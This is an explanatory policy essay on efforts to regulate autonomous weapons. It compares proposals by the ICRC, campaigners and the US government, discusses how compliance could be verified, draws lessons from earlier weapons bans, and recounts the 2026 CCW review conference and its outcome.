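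In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots also demands a ban on weapons that target people. It would prohibit any autonomous weapon that people can't meaningfully control as well, and it worries that governments now treat human control merely as a way of complying with IHL. If that were its only purpose, a machine that obeyed the law perfectly would not need human control. The campaign's *Statement on Box V* (2026) gives another reason for human control, which is that accountability is impossible without it. That goes too far, because a commander who recklessly launches a munition is to blame even if nobody could have stopped it afterwards. The campaign's *Box IV* (2026) asks states to turn the draft's recommendations on matters such as testing and training into legal duties. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*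 (2026) reports that some observers at a January consultation wanted the same.

A ban on weapons that target people would prevent an army from sending drones to look for people on their own. That would be a loss for a country with a long border and few soldiers, which might badly want drones that can stop an infantry assault after the enemy has jammed every radio. But the army could still use drones to defend its trenches. A pilot could mark an individual soldier on the screen and let software steer the drone for the last few hundred metres, since a person has chosen the target. The pilot could also control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect.

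### Existing law and national policy

According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions because international humanitarian law already applies in full and autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States also argues that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March. A 2018 American white paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service (2024), argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

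This is a good argument against a total ban but a much weaker one against a limit on how long or how widely a weapon may search, because an accurate weapon would stay legal under that limit. Relying on existing law also leaves each government to interpret it alone. Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful but not to publish the result, and some important military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, have never joined it. Austria warned at the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches".

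The American approach is the best documented. Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order last revised in January 2023, applies to the design, development, testing and use of autonomous weapons, and to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, according to the annotated text by Scharre (2023). Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input. If its software changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them.

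The directive does not ban any type of weapon, but it is stricter than the September report on design and development. Tan notes that several of its provisions resemble text that American diplomats helped delete in Geneva. A president can change the directive without anyone else's approval. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published a new version.

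In 2023 the United States launched the nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Those states commit to conducting legal reviews of weapons, testing them, training users to resist automation bias, and keeping the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't forbid any weapon. Its advantage is that it applies to all military AI, including software that only proposes targets.

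### Four weapons under the rules

Four weapons illustrate the differences. The first is the Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship against missiles. The second is a munition like the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. The third is a drone whose pilot has marked a vehicle and whose software finishes the attack after jamming cuts the link. The fourth is a small drone that searches a wood for men in a certain uniform. None of the texts names these weapons, so the entries below are interpretations.

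| | September 2026 report | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots | US directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Probably covered; legal with limits | Legal with limits | Legal if people can meaningfully control it | Legal; no senior review if the crew supervises |
| Radar-homing munition | Covered; legal if users can anticipate and limit its effects | Legal against military radars only | Legal only if the search is short and narrow enough for meaningful control | Legal after senior review |
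| Drone that finishes an attack without its link | Not covered, unless it can choose another target | Probably not covered, on the same condition | Probably not covered, on the same condition | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| Drone that hunts people | Covered; legal against combatants if it can comply with IHL | Forbidden | Forbidden | Legal after senior review |

The September description covers the Phalanx because the system, though built to shoot down missiles, could also shoot down a crewed aircraft. Including it does little harm, since its operators can comply by switching it on only when an attack is likely and the sky is clear of friendly aircraft, much as they do now.

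Launching the radar-homing munition is the last decision a human makes. If it searches ten square kilometres of desert for a few minutes, the person launching it can know fairly well what it will hit. If it circles for hours over a region with an airport, it might find a civilian radar, or a military one that the enemy has moved next to a hospital since the launch. The September text sets no numerical limit on search time, and neither the ICRC nor the campaigners have proposed one, so lawyers would have to argue about each case.

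The drone that loses its link falls mostly outside the rules, and rightly, since a person chose the target vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* likewise places "fire and forget" weapons in the American semi-autonomous category. But the September description depends on what a weapon is *capable* of doing. If a drone has one mode in which a pilot chooses the target and another in which it finds and attacks targets on its own, it counts as an autonomous weapon even while a pilot is flying it. A software update that added such a mode could therefore bring an army's whole fleet of piloted drones under the rules, which gives governments a reason to argue about what "capable" means.

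The proposals disagree most sharply about drones that hunt people. The September report would allow an army to send one against a trench line that civilians left long ago, provided the drone could recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers. The American directive would leave the decision to a few senior officials. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would forbid such drones in every case, however good their software became.

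### Which of the critics' arguments the rules answer

A ban on targeting people is the clearest answer to the dignity argument, and it also prevents machines from attacking soldiers whose surrender they fail to recognise. Rules on control, training and chains of command help establish who is to blame. Limits on the number of attacks could slow accidental escalation. If two forces of 100 drones each meet, and each drone may attack only once before a person authorises more, the exchange stops after at most 200 attacks. Those attacks could still start a war, but the pause gives officials a chance to find out what happened.

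None of these rules does much to address the argument that states use force more readily when their own troops are not at risk, because remotely piloted drones like the Reaper meet every test of human control. A government could sign the strictest proposed treaty and still repeat the entire US drone campaign in Pakistan.

To address this problem, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose forbidding autonomous weapons in combat without a meaningful human presence on the same battlefield. States would have to agree on whether a technician 20 kilometres behind the front counts as present, or only an infantryman. The rule would also cover only autonomous weapons, so a government that wanted a war without casualties could switch to remotely piloted ones. States could close that gap only by requiring human presence for remotely piloted drones too, and armies that bought them to keep people out of danger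 would be unlikely to agree.

AI targeting systems would mostly fall outside the red lines too. Officers approved the names on Lavender's list and the targets that Maven recommended in Iran, so a human intervened, even if only for 20 seconds. If Sari is right about the September wording, a targeting program might count as part of an autonomous weapon when it sends targets to one, but not when it sends them to a pilot in a crewed jet. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could make matters slightly worse by rewarding armies that keep a person in the chain only to press "accept". States could address this separately by requiring evidence from outside the program for each target and limiting how many proposals one officer may approve in an hour. The non-binding 2023 declaration covers such systems but contains neither rule.

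The rules also do little to protect people from their own government. The CCW deals with armed conflict, and Human Rights Watch reports that the September text refers only to IHL, whereas earlier versions referred to international law as a whole. Police who fire on a peaceful crowd are usually not engaged in armed conflict, so the rules usually wouldn't apply to them. The ICRC's ban would reach further because it covers development, and a police force can't easily buy a weapon that no company may develop.

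Nor would any of the texts cap the number of weapons. They could make an arms race less dangerous, but they wouldn't stop one.

### Checking that states comply

Suppose a treaty allows drones to search for tanks but not for people. An inspector examines a drone and finds a camera, a small computer and a program that recognises vehicles. The next week, a technician loads a program that recognises people. The drone looks the same, and the army could update thousands of others overnight. Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted things that are hard to hide or change quickly, such as missile silos, but the most important part of an autonomous weapon is its software.

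Inspectors could ask to read the file, but governments won't want to show rivals how their weapons recognise targets, since that would also reveal how to fool the weapons. Türkiye put on record that nobody should read the September report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Even a state that did share its code could replace it after the inspectors left.

Inspectors might check what the weapons have done. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep tamper-proof records of each attack. The weapon would store what its sensors detected, what the operator saw and when the operator gave the order. A computer would calculate a short code, called a hash, from the record, and the state would deposit the hash with an international body. The hash doesn't reveal the record's contents, but an altered record would no longer match it. After a suspicious strike,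 the state would hand over the record and inspectors would check it against the hash.

Inspectors would not need to open many records. If 5% of an army's attacks broke the rules, inspectors who opened 14 records at random would have a 51% chance of finding at least one violation, and with 60 records they would have a 95% chance. In the payoff table for an arms race, once inspectors caught at least half of all cheating, a state no longer gained by cheating on a rival that kept its word, so a modest sample could be enough.

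That calculation assumes honest records, however. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the state deposited it, but not that the record was true or that the state recorded every attack. Journalists who film a strike for which no hash exists have found a violation, but many strikes have no outside witnesses. A record also can't show whether the operator thought about the target before pressing the button. And because the records cover only past attacks, a state could obey the rules in every small conflict while keeping its people-hunting software ready for the first day of a big war, when an advantage would matter most.

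Physical limits on design are harder to undo than software limits. States could agree that certain drones must have small batteries, so that they can't circle for hours, or a separate circuit that keeps the warhead unarmed until it receives a coded radio signal. Engineers could remove the circuit, but only by opening every drone, which takes weeks and is easier to notice than a software update. But an enemy can jam the signal, and resistance to jamming is a main reason armies want autonomy. Battery limits seem more realistic. A drone could still choose its own target, but only within a limited time and distance of its launch.

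States could also ban categories that anyone can recognise, such as every small armed drone or every armed ground robot. Satellites and captured weapons would then provide fairly good evidence of cheating. But a ban on small armed drones would cover the remotely piloted ones on which Ukraine's defence depends, so it has almost no chance of being adopted while people have that war in mind. Rules that are easier to verify tend to forbid more weapons that are useful and unobjectionable. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be hard to verify, because the same quadcopter can carry software that complies with the ban or software that breaks it. The United Nations panel in Libya learned a good deal about the Kargu-2 but couldn't show that the drone had chosen its own targets.

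A rule still has value without inspectors, because military lawyers apply it, arms companies design for it, and soldiers who break it can face trial. But states should avoid making verification harder. The December draft would let them keep small numbers of prohibited weapons for training and developing countermeasures. According to Acheson, the chair said this exception came from the treaty banning cluster munitions, and a participant replied that the draft had left out that treaty's reporting requirements for the weapons kept. Without such reports, a rival can't tell whether a few drones are for training or are the start of an arsenal.

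### Limits set by companies

Armies buy much of their AI from private companies, which can refuse to sell it for certain uses. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its terms for Claude. Varella, who works for a peace organisation and supports a treaty, reports that these terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers didn't yet exist. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the Pentagon didn't want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but had to be free to use the model for all lawful purposes.

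If both statements were sincere, the two sides hardly disagreed about what the military should do with Claude that year, only about who should decide. Anthropic kept its terms, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". In March the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran, and would reportedly continue until it had phased the model out.

Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement. Its contract reportedly keeps the model from directing such weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit depends heavily on the Pentagon's policy and would loosen if that policy were relaxed. Directive 3000.09 requires human *judgment*, which American officials distinguish from control, and the government has ordered a new version of the directive. Anthropic's limit didn't depend on government policy, but a company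 can change its own terms, and Amodei's objection was about the reliability of present systems, which may improve.

Company limits also don't cover most of the weapons at issue. A drone that recognises tanks doesn't need a large language model, only a small image program that many firms, or a capable student, could write. Anthropic's terms also permitted the kind of AI targeting that critics currently fear most. Under those terms, Claude summarised documents in Maven while people approved the strikes.

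## Earlier weapons bans and the talks on autonomous weapons

States have agreed to give up whole types of weapon before, and their record since is the best evidence on whether they could agree on a red line for autonomous weapons and keep to it. Four modern bans are the closest comparisons.

| Weapon | Agreed | In force | Parties | Largest military powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 1992 | 1997 | 193 | None |
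| Blinding lasers | 1995 | 1998 | 111 | None |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | 1999 | about 160 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | 2010 | about 110 | United States, Russia, China, India |

### One conference, two weapons

In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers to blind enemy soldiers, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one at arms fairs. That October the first review conference of the CCW banned such weapons, before any army had used one in war. By May 2026 the ban had 111 parties, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). There is still no confirmed case of an army using such a laser in battle.

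The ban on blinding lasers shows that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance, but armies gave up very little. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so soldiers kept laser rangefinders and lasers that dazzle for a few seconds. A rifle also stops an enemy more reliably than a blinding laser does, so armies might not have adopted the weapon even without a treaty.

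The laser ban also depends on what a weapon is designed for, whereas the experts' description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do. A ban based on capability is harder to evade, since a government can claim any purpose for a piece of software, but it also covers many more weapons that armies want to keep.

The review conference that banned blinding lasers failed to ban anti-personnel mines. Armies owned more than 250 million of them, and in May 1996 the CCW's members agreed only to restrict their use. The forum was the same, so the different result probably came from how much armies wanted each weapon.

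### Two bans made without the largest powers

In October 1996, Canada invited other governments to sign a total ban on anti-personnel mines within 14 months. The governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in less than three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exemption for Korea, didn't get it, and stayed out of the treaty.

Members of the mine treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. About 40 of the 50 or so countries that once made mines have stopped, and the legal trade has almost ended. Campaigners who monitor the treaty counted about 25 people a day killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, and about nine a day in 2013. The treaty accounts for only part of this fall, because some wars ended in the early years and clearance teams were already at work. By 2024 the number had risen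 to about 17 a day, or 6,279 over the year, largely because of new wars and mines made by armed groups.

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area, and many fail to explode until somebody disturbs them. After Israel fired them heavily into southern Lebanon in 2006, the CCW's member states again failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway started a separate process. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty banning the weapon. The treaty's members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets, and there is no confirmed case of a member using cluster munitions since.

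The Dublin text exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and destroys or disables itself when it fails. States therefore treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to allow it, because it made the weapon less likely to kill bystanders. Inspectors can also count and weigh bomblets, but they would have no equally simple way to check whether a drone's software searches for people.

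Both bans influenced some countries that never joined. The United States has not used anti-personnel mines on any scale since 1991. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped production in 2016, saying they were politically difficult to sell. But this restraint weakened when the weapons became useful again. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send mines in 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine.

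### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The five countries want to be able to lay mines if Russia, which never joined the treaty, invades. Of the six NATO members that border Russia, only Norway stayed in it.

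Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty, which has no provision for suspension. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

About 97% of the members are still in the treaty, but few of them expect an invasion. The rest accepted a ban on a useful defensive weapon until a dangerous neighbour made them want the weapon back. A ban on autonomous weapons would face a similar problem, because drones that can hold a long border with few soldiers appeal to those countries for the same reason.

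### A verified ban that states still broke

States banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, but Iraq killed thousands of people with them in the 1980s. A 1992 treaty also banned possession and created a permanent inspectorate, which has confirmed the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members declared. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023.

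Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate that year. Western governments accuse Russia itself of poisoning a former spy in England with a nerve agent in 2018 and of using a choking agent in Ukraine.

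So even a ban with inspectors and almost universal membership didn't stop a government determined to break it and backed by a powerful ally. The ban still removed most of the weapons Syria could have used, and nearly all other members have kept to it.

### Which conditions autonomous weapons meet

Governments gave up weapons most readily when their armies could do without them. That was true of blinding lasers and, for most modern armies, of poison gas, which drifts with the wind and does little harm to troops wearing masks. Autonomous weapons largely don't meet this condition because they resist jamming and need few people, which makes them useful to armies.

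A ban limited to weapons that target people comes closer to meeting it, since a pilot could still mark an individual soldier on a screen. Such a ban would also follow a distinction states have made before. The mine treaty bans anti-personnel mines but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, and the ICRC's proposed wording closely resembles the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

Mines and cluster bombs were also easier to ban because anybody could recognise them, and surgeons and journalists could show what these weapons did to children. Autonomous weapons look like other weapons, and there may not yet be a death that outsiders can firmly attribute to one. Blinding lasers had no victims either when they were banned, but people can easily imagine going blind.

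Autonomous weapons still meet the timing condition, though perhaps not for long. They are not yet in wide use, so most armies have not built their plans around them.

All four of these comparisons are bans, but much of what states are discussing for autonomous weapons is restrictions on use. A 1936 rule on submarine warfare is a closer match for those restrictions, and it failed. It required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Nearly 50 states accepted it, including Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States. But a German submarine torpedoed a British passenger liner without warning on the first day of Britain's war with Germany, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack. The navies had kept their submarines, and obeying the rule put the submarine crews in danger. An army that has promised to let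 its drones search for only ten minutes will be similarly tempted to break that promise when it is losing.

### The talks from 2014 to 2025

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW at informal meetings in 2014. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the CCW's fifth review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate the "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

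The formal talks moved slowly. The group had ten days of formal meetings a year. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting used a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and delegates skipped the general debate.

Frustrated governments also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the concerns listed in the resolution, including "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts". Most of the world's governments have therefore endorsed the critics' central worry, though the resolution is not binding.

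### The road to the review conference

In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By the end of the group's session in March 2026, more than 70 supported doing so, according to campaigners and observers. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned that month that "we will be overtaken by technological developments". He also told Reuters that the UN secretary-general's goal of a binding agreement in 2026 would realistically be missed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

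In August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They meant machines that target people, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, but this did not settle what to do with it. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute, while the United States called the report a collective success.

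Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW and binds only the states that ratify it. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028. Six days later the First Committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions including China, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

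The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower count, taken midway through the review conference. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that even this count includes states that were merely open to negotiating a binding text. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 members. That share would have been more than enough to adopt a treaty in Oslo or Dublin, but any one CCW member can block a decision.

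### What the governments wanted

The seven states argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements while drafting a treaty, and that more discussion would only repeat old arguments. Austria said in September that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve any of the disagreements. Twelve years of talks give that view some support. But the experts made most of their progress in the last three years, once they had a text to work on, so discussion was of some use.

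In a paper of 4 November the United States proposed non-binding rules. According to 日本時事新聞, it argued that states could revise such rules as technology changes and apply them at once, without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is reasonable, because a definition written in 2027 may be out of date by 2035. The point about speed is weaker, because the American plan would have produced a first version by the end of 2029, whereas the mine treaty came into force 15 months after states signed it.

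Russia wants the experts' group to remain a "forum for discussions". It says existing law is sufficient and any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also calls the CCW the best possible place to discuss the subject and says discussion elsewhere is counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW, which helps explain this preference.

China's position is less clear. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Since 2018 it has favoured banning some autonomous weapons, but its working papers describe these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban in principle without giving up much that it is likely to build.

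Britain, France and Germany took different positions. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain had resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. Britain said in September that it wanted to preserve the consensus the experts had reached. France called for a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts. It had said in September that the mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. It also wanted experts to do more on matters such as legal reviews of modified weapons. Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. France and Germany had already jointly proposed a political declaration as a middle course in 2017.

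### The night of 20 November

Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They talked informally instead, and Russia kept out observers, including the European Union.

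Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that supports a treaty, describes how closed-door talks weakened the text. On Friday afternoon it still called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand. By about two on Saturday morning it had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow that allowed negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

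The final document doesn't record who objected or why, so this account relies on people who were in the room or spoke to those who were. Politico also reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

### What the mandate requires

The adopted text gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice. The experts must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In their 2028 report, they will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. They next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

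| | What to write | Deadline | Meeting days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 30 |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 30 |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 20 |

Russia and the United States got the veto they had sought, but the United States did not get the five-year mandate or the explicitly non-binding text it had wanted. Løvold's conclusion that both countries got what they had sought is therefore only partly right. The new mandate also goes a step beyond the old one, which only required the experts to collect elements for an instrument that somebody else might write.

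The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which campaigners have emphasized, matters less than the lack of a commitment to a treaty in the Geneva experts' mandate. In 2019, at Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the finished treaty in 2024. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, whereas the experts in Geneva don't know whether they are. A delegation that dislikes a proposed rule can therefore object to its content, to its being binding, or to both.

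Twenty days is also the fewest meeting days in the table, and the experts needed 30 just to agree on the elements. But the Oslo negotiations show that states can finish a treaty in three weeks if they agree on its purpose and none has a veto.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a significant step forward, since the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate unattainable.

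The conference couldn't even adopt an agenda, so Nakamitsu and Thöni are right that it could easily have ended without a mandate. But keeping the talks going is a small achievement compared with the goal of limiting weapons. The mandate doesn't restrict what any army may build or use before 2028, and a single government can block any restrictions after that.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

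The case for staying in the current talks is that the main military powers take part in them. A rule that the United States, Russia and China all accepted would cover far more of the world's autonomous weapons than one they rejected. India, South Korea and South Africa warn that parallel rules would fragment the law. South Africa also wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, so not all governments that favour a treaty favour leaving.

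The argument against keeping the talks in the CCW is that it has not adopted a protocol since 2003. The Trump administration will be in office until January 2029, so unless it or the Russian government changes its position, the 2028 report will face the same objections as the 2026 one. Russia can also veto a protocol even though the protocol would bind only the states that ratify it.

Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Ninety-eight states would be more than enough to call one. But the conference can agree on a protocol only with the full participation of every state present, which members have taken to mean consensus, so a single state could probably still block it.

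The General Assembly could start negotiations by a vote. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, the Assembly adopted the finished text within days, by 154 votes to 3. China joined that treaty in 2020. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. 122 states adopted it through a General Assembly process, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons seems likely to have a result between these two. Many countries could build the weapons, so there is no small group of owners that could stay out together, but the most advanced producers are already opposed.

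Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as they did in Oslo and Dublin. In den Bosch warned in March that some might do so if the CCW failed. This route is the fastest, and the rules could be stricter because they wouldn't need to satisfy Russia or the United States. But no government has yet taken the lead as Canada and Norway did. The First Committee's resolutions have so far directed states back to the CCW, and the vote of 163 is little indication of how many would follow Austria or Brazil into negotiations outside it.

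The two years until the report give governments that want a treaty enough time to prepare an alternative while the Geneva talks continue. They could draft a full text, agree on which weapons it should ban, and take it to the General Assembly if the experts fail again. That would also give Russia and the United States a reason to compromise in Geneva, where they would have more influence over the text than if others wrote it without them.

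### A treaty without the main producers

日本時事新聞 makes the most direct argument against such a treaty, from Japan's point of view. If Russia, China, North Korea and the United States stay out, the treaty would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The mine withdrawals suggest this worry is realistic. A treaty among willing states would probably attract countries that feel safe and lose members that come to feel less safe.

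A treaty could still slow the spread of autonomous weapons. Dozens of countries have acquired armed drones in the past decade, most of them by buying from abroad, and the treaty's members could promise not to buy or sell drones that hunt people. Companies might also respond, as Textron did when it gave up cluster munitions even though its own government had never banned them. The effect would be weaker for autonomous weapons, because a firm can sell a drone as remotely piloted and the buyer can add the software later.

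Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would put some pressure on allies that had not joined. After Britain joined the cluster-munitions treaty, the United States removed its stocks from British territory. But Germany, also a member, let American cluster munitions cross its territory on their way to Ukraine in 2023, so members will make exceptions for allies when they think the cause is good enough.

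The treaty would do little about the largest arsenals. It would not stop an American or Russian commander from sending a swarm, or slow a crisis between China and the United States. The countries most likely to start wars with autonomous weapons are among the least likely to sign it.

Its members could, however, decide what the treaty covers, including matters outside the CCW's scope. They could, for example, forbid their police to use autonomous weapons, which would protect people in those countries even if no great power joined. The governments most tempted to use such weapons against crowds would probably stay out, but a law passed under a moderate government might make it harder for a repressive successor to buy them.
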